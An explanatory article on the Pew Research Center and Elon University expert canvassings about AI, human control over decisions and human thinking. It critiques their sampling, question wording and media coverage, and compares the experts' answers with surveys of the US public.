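# The Pew and Elon University expert canvassings on AI, human agency and thinking

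## How the canvassings work and what the earlier ones found

Since 2004 Elon University, in North Carolina, has asked technologists, scholars, business people, activists and policy people to predict how digital technology will change human life. Until 2023 it did so with the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation best known for its opinion polls. The organisers call each round a canvassing: they choose whom to invite to answer questions and write comments, and they do not claim that the respondents represent anyone else. This method and most of its problems are much older than the current wave of AI. Several rounds have dealt with artificial intelligence. Three reports most directly address whether people will keep control over important decisions and keep their ability to think: "The Future of Human Agency" (2023), "Being Human in 2035" (2025) and "Building a Human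 Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age" (2026).

### Origins

Janna Anderson, a professor of communications at Elon, and Lee Rainie, who led Pew's research on the internet, have run the series from the start. It grew out of a study of past predictions about the internet. Rainie proposed that Elon do the study, modeled on *Forecasting the Telephone*, a 1983 book by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool about what people around 1900 thought the telephone would do to society. Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet* dates the proposal to 2000, while Pew Research Center dates it to mid-2001. With more than $30,000 from Pew, Anderson and 65 students then collected over 4,200 public predictions that about 1,000 people had made between 1990 and 1995.

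In September 2004 Pew emailed a 24-question survey to many of those people. It also went to newer experts, according to the invitation text in Pew Research Center (2005). *The Future of the Internet I* (2005) reports 1,286 responses by November 1.

Anderson and Rainie had run 12 canvassings by the end of 2020, and the autumn 2023 round was the 17th. One canvassing can fill several reports, and the answers they collected in mid-2016 went into six. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) therefore numbers its latest report the 52nd. Of those 52 reports, 49 date from the partnership with Pew. In 2023 Rainie left Pew to direct Elon's center, then called the Imagining the Internet Center, which relaunched under its present name in February 2024. Anderson stayed on as co-author, and the procedure hardly changed. The main addition was polls of the American public, which the Elon center began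 to pair with its canvassings.

### The procedure

The organisers start with a list of people from the 1990–1995 collection, people they found for earlier rounds, and people they add for the topic at hand. In *A New Age of Enlightenment?*, Rainie and Anderson (2024) report inviting 2,000 people to the autumn 2023 round, more than 1,000 of whom had joined the database that season. The organisers email everyone on the list a link to a web questionnaire and encourage them to pass it on.

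The questionnaire begins with multiple-choice questions, sometimes introduced by a preamble that gives a hopeful and a worried view of the subject. An open question then asks respondents to explain their choice or write an essay. The 2026 version had three multiple-choice questions followed by the essay, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*. Many people skip the written part. In the summer 2022 canvassing on human agency, 540 people responded and 342 explained their answer. Respondents may sign their comments or stay anonymous, as about half did in 2018, and those who stay anonymous can describe their expertise instead.

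Anderson and Rainie then sort the answers into themes and print many of them, lightly edited. Elon University's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure* (2026) reports that they used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help identify the broad themes that year, but not to write the text. They also asked the essayists about their own use of LLMs, and 74% of the 197 who replied said they had written without any help from one.

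The Imagining the Digital Future Center's summary of the autumn 2023 answers presents five themes as the insights respondents expressed most often, but it uses "some" and "many" instead of giving numbers.

The canvassings use the word "expert" loosely. Of the 342 respondents who named their main area of interest in 2022, 37% were professors or teachers, 15% futurists or consultants, 15% research scientists, and 7% technology developers or administrators, according to Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*. Of those who gave a location, 73% were in North America. Most respondents think about technology and society for a living, and probably only a small share build AI systems.

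### Why the percentages have no margin of error

A margin of error measures how far a survey result is likely to be from the true figure because of chance in who was picked. In a probability-based survey, a pollster picks *n* people by chance from a defined population. If a share *p* of that population holds some view, the share in the sample will fall within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p* in about 95 of every 100 such samples. In 2018, 63% of 979 canvassed experts expected AI to leave most people better off. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a margin of 3 percentage points.

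A margin of sampling error would be meaningless here because the 979 respondents are not a random sample, and there is no complete list of technology experts to draw one from. The main concern is that people with strong hopes or fears about AI may be more likely to respond than people without them, a bias that a larger sample would not remove.

The response rates are also an unreliable guide. Fewer than 10% of those invited appear to have responded in 2018, about 5% in 2022 and about 16% in autumn 2023. But people who got the link from a friend are counted in the replies and not in the invitations, so the true rates are lower by an unknown amount. Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018) describes this "snowball" effect as small, but it has not always been small. Campus Technology's *We’d Like Your Opinion Updated* (2005) reports that 400 early predictors were invited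 to the first survey, which received 1,286 replies, though some of those will have come from the newer experts. In the round that closed in January 2010, 371 of the 895 respondents were longtime participants, and the other 524 had come in through other experts or some association with Pew.

Pew polls the public differently. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, says that the organisation recruits by mail from randomly selected home addresses and does not use opt-in surveys, which people can sign up for themselves. Kennedy's main worry about opt-in polls is bots and bogus respondents who answer for money, which is hardly a problem with a list of invited professionals. Self-selection still affects the canvassings, and Anderson and Rainie state in report after report that the results describe only the people who took part.

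The written material is still useful despite these limits. An argument is no weaker because its author volunteered it, and several hundred informed people will together raise most of the considerations that matter, including some the organisers had not thought of. But the essays do not show how common a view is among experts at large.

### The AI canvassings of 2018 and 2023

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018) asked whether by 2030 AI would most likely "enhance human capacities and empower them", leaving most people better off most of the time, or reduce human autonomy and agency so much that most people would not be better off. The answers were 63% for the hopeful option and 37% for the other. These percentages add up to 100%, so they presumably exclude the 25 people who chose neither option.

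This question ties agency to welfare, so no answer fit someone who expected AI to erode people's independence and still make them healthier and richer. The comments suggest many respondents held that view. Elon University counted 92% of respondents, including optimists, as voicing some concern. Two of the worries that Anderson and colleagues identified became the subject of later canvassings: that people hand decisions to "black box" tools they do not understand, and that growing dependence weakens their ability to think for themselves. Kostas Alexandridis, who has written on multi-agent systems, expected that autonomy "will be sacrificed and replaced by convenience". The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thought a good outcome more likely than not, but objected to being asked for a prediction because the result depends on what people choose to do.

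In the Fortune article *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, Kelleher (2018) also misreported the tally by changing "not better off" to "worse off". Anyone who expected no change would have had to choose "not better off" too. Kelleher also called the respondents AI experts, a label that fits only some of them.

Pew Research Center published *As AI Spreads* in June 2023. Its 305 respondents answered between late December 2022 and February 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They described the best and the most harmful changes they expected by 2035, then said how they felt about them: 42% were equally excited and concerned, 37% were more concerned than excited, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Pew adds the first two figures and reports that 79% were at least as concerned as excited, but it would be just as fair to add the first and last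 and report that 60% were at least as excited as concerned.

These numbers don't show that experts are souring on AI, because each comes from a different question put to a different mix of people. In 2018, 63% were hopeful when asked about welfare. In 2022, a question about the design of machines found 56% doubting that people would easily control most AI-aided decisions. A later question about mood found only 18% mainly excited.

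In autumn 2023 Rainie and Anderson changed the format, asking about 250 experts to rate AI's impact by 2040 on 25 areas of life, on a scale from far more positive to far more negative. Most expected a mainly positive effect on healthcare (78%) and day-to-day work tasks (72%), and a mainly negative effect on privacy (79%) and politics and elections (67%). They were more divided on access to accurate, trusted information, probably the item closest to the question of thinking, with 44% expecting a mainly positive effect, 34% a mainly negative one and 22% an even mix. One theme in the essays was that AI could enfeeble humanity by weakening critical thinking, reading and decision-making.

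This was also the first canvassing accompanied by a public poll, a probability-based Ipsos survey of 1,021 US adults. Mainly negative effects on privacy were expected by 66% of the public and 79% of the experts, but only the public could answer "not sure", which 17% did. Excluding them and the few who refused, the public figure is about 80%. The poll also asked a question closer to human control, whether people can design AI that consistently makes decisions in people's best interest in complex situations. Of the public, 31% said yes, 31% said no and 38% were not sure.

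### Did earlier predictions come true?

None of the AI canvassings described above has reached its target year, so any test of the experts' predictions has to use older questions. A 2014 report on AI and robotics looked ahead to 2025, but it was about jobs. The question closest to human thinking, from the 2010 round, was about the internet and intelligence. In 2008 the writer Nicholas Carr argued in The Atlantic that easy searching and constant browsing were spoiling his capacity for deep reading. The futurist Jamais Cascio replied a year later that people were developing "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve new problems without relying on stored knowledge. Anderson and Rainie's *Does Google Make Us Stupid?* turned this dispute into two scenarios for 2020. In one, internet use has enhanced human intelligence, people "become smarter and make better choices", and Carr was wrong. In the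 other, it has not enhanced intelligence and may be lowering the IQs of most heavy users, and Carr was right.

Of all 895 respondents, 76% chose the first scenario and, according to MarketingProfs, 21% chose the second. Later accounts often give 81% and 16%, but according to eWeek those figures cover only the 371 longtime participants. Some of the press reported the vote as a factual finding. Discover's *And the Survey Says*, for example, told readers the survey had found that Google was making people smarter.

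Some of the sharpest criticism of the format came from participants. "The question is flawed," wrote Alex Halavais of the Association of Internet Researchers, who expected Google to make intelligence different, not greater or smaller. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council thought it a mistake to treat intelligence as one undivided thing. In *Official*, a blog post about taking part, Andreas Kluth called another of the paired questions "a false dichotomy". According to Elon University (2019), the organisers had warned participants that they would probably struggle with the choices, and said they hoped the struggle would inspire them to write. That is a reasonable defence of using the question as a prompt, but a poor one for publishing the percentages.

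Ten years later the organisers checked how accurate the forecasts had been. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) picked eight trends from the four canvassings that had looked ahead to 2020 and interviewed some of the original respondents. They concluded that many forecasts were "on the mark", while others had missed much of what shaped the technology. Respondents had foreseen the spread of mobile connections well, but virtual reality had caught on less than some expected. In the 2010 round, 72% had agreed that the internet would make institutions significantly more efficient and responsive by 2020. Looking back, Downes was surprised at how slowly this was happening.

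The audit is sympathetic to the canvassings. Two of its three authors had run them, and the three chose which predictions to examine, without scoring them. They reach no verdict on intelligence. They quote the 81% without mentioning that it belongs to a subgroup, call intelligence a "nebulous" concept, and cite a 2019 research overview that reported signs of harm to attention but also support for the idea that the internet lets people reach beyond what they have learned. Carr told them that the research had given his argument "broad new support", though he is hardly a neutral judge of that.

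Probably no one could have scored the question, because that would require an agreed measure of intelligence and some estimate of what it would have been without the internet. The first scenario also includes both smarter people and better choices, and one could come true without the other. Even with a clear outcome, the tally could not be graded in the usual way, which is to compare the probability each person gave with what happened, because these respondents gave no probabilities. Someone who thought the first scenario only slightly more likely than the second ticked the same box as someone who was certain, so 76% agreement does not mean the scenario had a 76% chance of coming true.

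A 2007–08 question on social tolerance was closer to testable because its scenario named some signs to look for, such as less violence and fewer hate crimes. A 56% majority rejected the scenario. But Vogels and colleagues did not track those signs from 2008 to 2020. They cite a count of more than 1,000 American hate groups in early 2019, which cannot show a change because it covers only one year.

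The written answers from 2010 have held up better than the vote. Cascio, who had been on the optimistic side, told the organisers in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, and that forecasters of the time had confused the mind with intelligence. At least one respondent, Larry Press of California State University, did consider emotion in 2010. He wrote that changes in emotion and personality would probably be more marked than changes in intelligence, a possibility that neither scenario covered.

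## The 2023 canvassing on who will control decisions

Pew and Elon released "The Future of Human Agency" in February 2023. They had asked whether, by 2035, the design of AI-powered machines, bots and systems would let people "easily be in control" of "most tech-aided decision-making" that affects them. Respondents could answer only yes or no, and Pew reports that 56% chose no and 44% yes.

More than 10,000 people received an invitation and 540 replied, most of them with a written explanation. Pew Research Center describes the people invited as "experts and members of the interested public", but calls those who replied simply experts. The questionnaire was open from June 29 to August 8, 2022, though Elon University's *Imagining the Internet Center/Pew Research report* gives the dates as June 28 to August 22. Both closing dates are at least three months before the release of ChatGPT.

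Most respondents were in North America, and professors and teachers were the largest occupational group. Of those who gave personal details, 75% were men and 5% were entrepreneurs or business leaders.

Anderson and Rainie sorted each side's explanations into three themes but did not count how many people voiced each theme. People who answered no said that powerful owners have little incentive to give users control, that people prefer convenience, and that the systems are too complex. People who answered yes said that societies adapt through law and norms, that markets reward companies for offering control, and that human agency will grow in some areas and shrink in others.

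### Would companies offer control?

The two sides disagreed most directly about business. Christopher Savage, a Washington specialist in law and regulation, said a good AI system could in theory help people make rational decisions in their own interest, but suspected that in practice most systems would come from organisations with "an interest in steering people's decisions". Alejandro Pisanty of the National Autonomous University of Mexico expected companies and governments to settle the matter between them, leaving citizens "very little chance to influence choices".

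Stephen Downes, who had objected to the 2010 questions, posted his full response to the canvassing online. He thought people would keep the final say over things like groceries, holidays and the temperature at home, but that sellers would use AI to decide which options people saw and to charge each buyer a different price. He wrote that technology giving people more control would exist by 2035, but that companies would have no reason to offer it.

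Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, took the opposite view, arguing that people will not use a system that does not improve their lives and the company will not be able to sell it. An anonymous telecommunications policy expert gave the example of automatic transmissions, many of which now let the driver change gear by hand because buyers value the option.

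The market argument works best where the person who wants control is the customer. A driver can buy another car, but a loan applicant does not choose the bank's scoring software, and a defendant does not choose the court's. Gus Hosein, executive director of Privacy International, made a similar point, urging Pew Research Center to look beyond consumer products to border agencies, welfare systems, employers and the police. Peter Levine of Tufts University expected AI to help people choose among available options, as in a supermarket, "because it is good for sales". He was more worried about whether people could build a life around their own principles and whether groups could deliberate and act together. Atkinson could be right about most products while Savage and Pisanty are right about many of the most important decisions.

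### Do people want control, and could they use it?

Paul Jones, an emeritus professor of information science at the University of North Carolina, compared Google with the CD-ROM databases of the 1990s, when searchers learned to write careful queries. Searchers can still override Google's defaults, Jones told Pew Research Center, "but all evidence shows they don't". Heather Roff, a researcher on military technology at the Brookings Institution, cited studies showing that people get lazy about monitoring automated systems and trust them too much. John King of the University of Michigan said most people click "Accept" on website cookies because refusing them takes extra work and may have drawbacks for the user.

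These observations are about behaviour, but the question was about design. A search engine with an override is designed to allow control, even if hardly anyone uses the override. One anonymous research scientist expected designers to let people be in control, but thought that many would not understand how to use that control or would not bother. Pew Research Center printed this comment among the arguments for "no", where it belongs only if "easily" in the question means easily enough that people actually take control.

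Handing over a decision can also be a sensible use of control. Gary Marchionini, a dean at the University of North Carolina, was happy to leave antilock braking to the car but wanted to choose a medical treatment in conversation with a doctor. Jeremy Foote, who studies online communities, found it hard to imagine people giving up their agency and expected them to find new places to exercise it. Much depends on whether people can take a decision back, which they cannot meaningfully do once they have lost the skill to make it. Giacomo Mazzone, of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, told Pew Research Center that most of humanity would probably find its skills "significantly degraded", as happened to mental arithmetic after the pocket calculator.

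The argument that AI is too complex for ordinary people to control has weakened since 2022, at least for tools that people operate themselves. A computer science professor at an Ivy League university told Pew Research Center that even engineers struggled to fully understand GPT-3, an early LLM, so lay people could hardly make informed decisions about using such systems. But people can operate things they do not understand. Jeff Johnson of the University of San Francisco gave the example of consumer drones, which are easy to fly because AI keeps them stable. Lenhart Schubert of the University of Rochester doubted that AI assistants would make new technology easy for everyone to use by 2035. Within months, ChatGPT let people direct software in ordinary language. This is less help to someone contesting a credit score, because the bank gives the software its instructions.

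Progress in AI has also weakened some of the optimists' arguments. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, expected AI to support consequential decisions rather than make them, because its grasp of tone, nuance and priority would always be limited. Current models handle tone and nuance far better than the systems of 2022, so that is no longer a strong reason to expect humans to stay in charge. Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, gave a reason that does not depend on AI staying weak. He thought people would want the final say on whether to go to war or whom to vote for because they disagree about what the goals should be.

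### Rotenberg's forecast and the EU AI Act

Anderson and Rainie labelled the theme about law and norms "Humans and tech always positively evolve", a stronger claim than many of the people they quoted under it made. Anthony Patt, a professor of policy at ETH Zürich, wrote that people eventually come together to solve a problem, "even if the progress is uneven and slow". He may well be right, but his view gives little reason to expect a solution by 2035.

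Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told Pew Research Center that over the next decade governments would pass laws on AI systems that affect fundamental rights and public safety. He expected the laws to set high standards, including for human oversight, and said, "Systems that do not meet these standards will be shut down."

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, so this was partly a prediction that a pending bill would pass, which it did in 2024. Like the canvassing question, Article 14 of the Act concerns design. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively and override or stop them.

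The oversight duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the first were due in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Both dates fall within Rotenberg's decade. Rotenberg was right that binding law would come, at least in Europe, but it is too early to say whether regulators will shut down systems that break it. The delay counts somewhat against the view of Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen, who saw "no reason" why the trend towards more regulation of automated decisions would stop.

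Even full enforcement would not give control to everyone a system affects. The person overseeing a hiring system will usually work for the employer, and a rejected applicant cannot stop the system. Adam Nagy of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who welcomed the Act, told Pew Research Center that the human overseer "might simply serve as a rubber stamp". Micah Altman of MIT thought that officials who see mostly automated analyses and summary scores could do little more than catch the most obvious anomalies.

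### Which humans?

J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, rejected the organisers' framing of the issue. He said that in 2035 society will be asking "which humans are in control", whether they understand what their systems do, and whether anyone will hold them accountable for failures. Foote, who answered yes, wrote that "human agency is deeply involved in designing the systems". Foote and Matias could be describing the same future if designers count as the humans in control.

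The prediction that agency will grow in some areas and shrink in others is probably the safest of the six, but it also hardly helps to choose between yes and no. Cindy Cohn, executive director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expected some people to control important decisions about their own lives, depending on how much power they already have. Pew Research Center put this among the arguments for yes, but noted that quite a few people who answered no also expected broad inequality. Steven Miller, formerly of Singapore Management University, thought companies and other organisations would build both kinds of system on a large scale.

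### What the 56% measures

The answer depends largely on how a respondent reads "easily" and "most." Ebenezer Bowles, an activist and blogger, wrote to Pew Research Center that the issue was whether humans would "easily" be in control, not whether they would be in control at all, and that little about dealing with banks, agencies and medical providers comes easily to non-experts. "Most" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the number of decisions or to their importance. If software helps someone with 20 decisions, that person might easily overrule it on 19 of them, such as routes, playlists and room temperature, but not on a mortgage application. The person would then control most of the decisions by number, and might still reasonably answer no.

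The question had no "unsure" option either, so someone who thought the two outcomes equally likely had to pick one or skip it. Calton Pu, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the organisers had simplified a complex question to get a binary answer.

Pew Research Center describes the 44% in two ways that do not quite match. On its main report page, it writes that they "agreed with the statement" that systems will allow easy control, but on its methodology page, it writes that they "hope or expect" this. The answer option itself was a plain prediction, but some of the comments mix hope with expectation. Erhardt Graeff of Olin College, for example, began a prediction with "What I hope and believe". If some people chose yes out of hope, fewer than 44% expected easy control. Pew does not say how many did so, and there is no similar doubt about the 56%.

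The 2018 question had tied human autonomy to whether most people would be better off, but the 2022 question left welfare out, so experts who answered no were not necessarily predicting harm. Jones told Pew Research Center that the organisers should have asked, "Is this a good thing for humans?" Marcus Foth, an informatics professor in Australia, thought it would be good if the people now in control were no longer making the decisions in 2035, according to Elon University.

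Retellings changed the question further. In its announcement, Elon University replaced "most tech-aided decision-making" with "key decision-making" for the 56% and "essential decision-making" for the 44%, and left out "easily" when describing the 44%. MediaPost's *The Future of Human Agency Give or Take 12 Years* reported that 56% did not believe humans would still be in control of key decisions by 2030. This changed an answer about design into one about outcomes, and changed the date from 2035 to 2030.

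The size of the majority also means little, because the respondents were not a random sample. If they had been, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44/540), or about 4 percentage points, and the true share would very likely lie between 52% and 60%. But about 95% of the people invited did not answer. If there were exactly 10,000 invitations and all 540 respondents had received one, about 302 of those invited said no and 9,460 did not answer. If the nonrespondents were evenly split, another 4,730 would have said no, bringing the total to 5,032, or 50.3% of everyone invited. If 49.6% of them would have said no, there would be no majority. Nobody knows how they would have answered, and an even split is only an illustration, but plausible assumptions about them are enough to eliminate the majority.

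### Do people feel in control now?

A later pair of surveys gives better evidence of how people see their own position. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October 2024. The adults came from a randomly recruited panel, and their results have a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. To find the experts, Pew Research Center listed the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, emailed the 7,933 people in the United States whose addresses it could find, and checked that their work or research related to AI.

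This group was more clearly defined than the canvassing's, but about 87% of those emailed are not in the results. Pew gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for the experts, which does not account for any difference between those who answered and those who did not. It also warns that the results represent only the experts who responded.

| View of AI in one's own life | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
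| Has little or no control over whether AI plays a part | 59% | 46% |
| Has a great deal or quite a bit of control | 14% | 23% |
| Would like more control | 55% | 57% |
| Is comfortable with the present amount | 19% | 38% |
| Is not sure how much control to want | 26% | 4% |

These figures cannot confirm the 56%, because they concern people's control over AI's role in their own lives today, while the canvassing asked about the design of systems in 2035. They do show that feeling little control is common among people who work on AI, and that people can feel this way and still be enthusiastic. McClain and colleagues found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, while 15% were more concerned than excited.

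More than half of both groups say they want more control, which seems to contradict the claim, in the argument from convenience, that people don't care about it. Jones and King would probably reply that people say this and then accept the default settings anyway. The survey didn't record what people do, so it can't show whether that is true.

It also gives a reason to be careful with the complaints about corporate incentives in the canvassing. Among the AI experts, 60% of those at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A canvassing with many professors and few business people will probably include more distrust of companies than one with the opposite mix. The academics may be right, and people in industry have their own reasons to think well of their industry.

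## The 2025 canvassing on how AI will change human abilities

The 2022 question, which split respondents 56% to 44%, was about the design of machines. At the end of 2024, Anderson and Rainie asked instead whether living with AI would make people better or worse at thinking, deciding, learning and dealing with one another. The Imagining the Digital Future Center published the answers in *Being Human in 2035* on April 2, 2025.

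The organisers emailed more than 2,000 people, over 1,000 of them new to their list, and kept the questionnaire open from December 27, 2024 to February 1, 2025. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The methodology for this report*, 301 people answered some part of it. About 250 to 260 answered each multiple-choice question, and 191 answered the open-ended question, for which the organisers suggested an essay of 500 to 1,000 words. Of those who gave a location, 64% were in North America.

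The first question asked how much AI was likely to change "the essence of being human" over the next decade. Half the respondents expected changes for better and worse in fairly equal measure, 23% expected change mostly for the worse, and 16% mostly for the better. A later question asked only about the size of the change, and 61% expected it to be either "deep and meaningful" or "fundamental, revolutionary".

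### Twelve capacities

Between those two questions, the organisers listed twelve human capacities and asked how AI would affect each by 2035. In July 2025 the Elon center asked 1,005 American adults about the same list, in a probability-based survey with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The public's figures below come from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings*. "Negative" means a respondent expected more negative change than positive, and "positive" means the reverse. Everyone else expected an even mix or little change, or did not know.

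| Capacity | Experts: negative | Experts: positive | Public: negative | Public: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity and willingness to think deeply | 50% | 21% | 53% | 14% |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% | 14% | 55% | 9% |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48% | 16% | 43% | 17% |
| Trust in shared values and norms | 48% | 10% | 41% | 9% |
| Mental well-being | 45% | 14% | 42% | 12% |
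| Empathy and moral judgment | 45% | 12% | 49% | 8% |
| Individual agency | 44% | 29% | 49% | 11% |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39% | 18% | 42% | 9% |
| Metacognition (analytical thinking about thinking) | 36% | 27% | 53% | 10% |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29% | 42% | 38% | 24% |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30% | 40% | 48% | 16% |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30% | 39% | 45% | 17% |

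The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) writes that "most of these experts" predicted mostly negative change in the first nine areas, and that "pluralities" expected mostly positive change in the last three. But the results in both lists are pluralities, meaning the largest share when no answer has more than half. Two of the negative shares are exactly 50%, and the rest are lower. The center includes the 36% who were negative about metacognition under "most", but not the 42% who were positive about curiosity.

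Metacognition is the weakest case of the nine. The gap between 36% and 27% is about 23 people, and 61% of respondents chose positive change, an even mix or little change. Leaving out the people who answered "I don't know" would lift four of the nine just over half, but the other five would still lack a majority.

The count of nine losses to three gains also depends on how the organisers drew up the list. Empathy and emotional intelligence overlap but count as two losses, while decision-making and problem-solving count as one gain. This may partly explain why so few respondents gave a gloomy answer to the overall question. Someone could expect harm in most of these areas and still think that gains elsewhere, such as in medicine, would balance it. Respondents also answered the overall question before they saw the list.

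### Where the public was more worried

The public gave more negative than positive answers for all twelve capacities. The negative share was above 50% for three of them, but only social and emotional intelligence, at 55%, exceeded 50% by more than the margin of error.

Experts and the public differ most on the capacities related to reasoning. The public gave negative answers more often than the experts did, by 18 percentage points for decision-making, 17 for metacognition, 15 for creativity and 9 for curiosity. For the other eight capacities, the difference is at most 7 points in either direction. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) lists agency among the subjects on which experts and the public had similar levels of concern. Their shares of negative answers were similar (44% of experts and 49% of the public), but 29% of experts expected an improvement, compared with 11% of the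 public.

Members of the public also said "I don't know" more often, at 10% to 15% for each capacity compared with 2% to 7% of the experts. This makes some of the differences between the groups misleading. Counting only people who gave a definite answer narrows the gap in worry about trust in shared values, from 48% of the experts and 41% of the public to about 52% and 48%. On decision-making, the same adjustment widens the gap, to 31% of the experts and 53% of the public, so the public's uncertainty can't explain it.

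The comparison has other weaknesses. The public answered about six months after the experts, and the center warns that the rapid spread of AI in between might account for some of the differences. About a third of the experts who gave a location were outside North America, while the survey covered only US adults. The center calls the two sets of questions identical, but the overall question was about "AI and related technologies" for the experts and about LLMs for the public, so the two groups' answers to it are less comparable than those in the table. On that question, 25% of the public expected change mostly for the worse, 9% mostly for the better and 41% an even mix, while 20% did not know.

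Adults with more formal education were more likely to expect negative effects. The center finds this striking because educated people are usually more positive about new technology. It also makes the gap between the experts and the public harder to explain. The experts are presumably highly educated, so if education were all that mattered, they should have been more worried about decision-making than the public, but they were much less worried. They may have had more experience of using AI well, or people who like technology may be more likely to join a list of technology experts, but neither survey can show whether either explanation is right.

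### Better decisions, less independence

The experts' answers on agency and decision-making seem to conflict. More of them expected AI to harm "the ability to act independently in the world" than to improve it, but more expected improvement than harm in decision-making and problem-solving.

The two answers are compatible, because a decision can improve while the person contributes less to it. Someone who asks an AI assistant to compare forty insurance policies may get a better policy but do less of the choosing. The question called for a comparison with the time "when humans were not operating with advanced AI tools", so a respondent could reasonably count whatever a person achieves with the tool as part of that person's ability. The questionnaire defined agency as acting independently, so respondents had less reason to count those achievements as agency.

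According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, some optimists expected AI to take over low-priority tasks and free people's attention for important ones. Liselotte Lyngsø, a Danish futures consultant, imagined tools that would let people see the long-term effects of choices such as a career change. Laura Montoya of the Accel AI Institute also expected AI to bring efficiencies, but thought human agency would shrink if people "begin to defer critical thinking to algorithms".

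The center publishes only totals for each question, so it is unknown how many respondents expected both less agency and better decision-making. If the same people answered both questions, that share could be anything from zero to 40%. Since 44% were negative about agency and 30% about decision-making, at least 14% were negative about agency but not about decision-making.

Nearly equal shares of the public were negative about agency (49%) and decision-making (48%). This may be because more of them took "abilities" to mean what people can do without help.

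### How abilities might decline

The essays are gloomier than the tallies. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that an "overwhelming majority" of the essayists concentrated on potential problems. Very few of them described curiosity as growing, even though hopeful answers about it led by 13 points in the tallies. People with a warning to give may have been more willing to write an essay.

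Annette Markham, a professor of media literacy at Utrecht University, told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that outsourcing any analytical process erodes the skill because people stop practising it. Markham called this worrying "if humans' well-being is still tied" to making their own informed decisions. That condition is important because people can lose a skill without being worse off, as many have with navigating by the stars.

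Russell Poldrack, a neuroscientist at Stanford, told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that people would hand over their thinking because most of them find mental effort unpleasant most of the time, and AI makes it easy to avoid. Charles Ess, an emeritus professor of ethics at the University of Oslo, distinguished deskilling, in which people lose abilities they had, from "no-skilling", in which they never get the chance to acquire them. No-skilling is probably harder to notice, because the people affected don't remember ever having the skill.

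Lior Zalmanson (2025), a professor at Tel Aviv University, was more concerned with who owns the assistants. He argued that people will feel they command a perfect servant while the companies and governments that control it gain influence over their choices and relationships, which he called a "paradox of control". This would be hard to detect by asking people whether they feel in control, because those affected would say they do.

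Zalmanson also described how people whose job is to oversee AI may lose their own skill and confidence. A doctor who spends the day approving a system's diagnoses gets little practice at diagnosing, and comes to doubt their own judgment whenever it differs from the system's. This is a serious difficulty for laws that rely on human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, because an overseer with full authority to overrule a system can gradually lose the expertise needed to know when to do it.

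Vint Cerf, a vice president at Google and one of the inventors of the internet's basic protocols, wrote in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part II* that LLMs are so easy to use, and seem so rational, that they "will almost certainly lead to unwarranted trust". They sound confident even when they are wrong, and even people whose own skills are intact can be misled if they don't check. Models make fewer mistakes now than they did in January 2025, so more of the trust is warranted. But people who rarely see an error will probably check less, and the remaining errors could do more damage as AI agents act on their behalf. Cerf wanted such agents to keep audit trails so that people can find out what went wrong.

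Glenn Ricart, founder of the technology nonprofit US Ignite, told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that people who accept AI's answers without question "may lose trust in their own reasoning". He did not expect this to happen to everyone. He expected people who already think before they speak to keep doing so, and those who tend to take what others say as fact to treat AI the same way.

### The hopeful replies

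Some respondents thought AI could improve people's reasoning by helping them understand their own biases and patterns of thought, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's summary. For instance, someone could ask an assistant to find the weakest step in an argument before acting on it. Bart Knijnenberg of Clemson University thought AI could support people's intellectual work much as computers and the internet have done, or could erode it by pushing them into habits that suit the machine. He wrote that the outcome depends on how people develop and apply the systems.

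AI can help people reflect on themselves only if they want to. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, made this point about learning in general, saying that people who lack the motivation to use AI as a learning tool just receive answers from it.

Other respondents wrote about ownership. Richard Reisman, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the next decade would determine whether tools for thought serve their users or the companies that build them. He considered the current direction wrong but still reversible. The futurist John Smart put his hopes in personal AIs that keep their owners' data private and that owners can adjust by talking to them. He expected most of the benefit to come after 2035, and feared that until then most people would "continue to give up agency, creativity, decision-making and other vital skills".

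User-controlled AI would be a good answer to Zalmanson's paradox of control. It would do much less to address Markham's worry, because an assistant that serves only its owner can still do all of the owner's thinking. It might make the problem worse, since people would have one less reason to be wary of the assistant.

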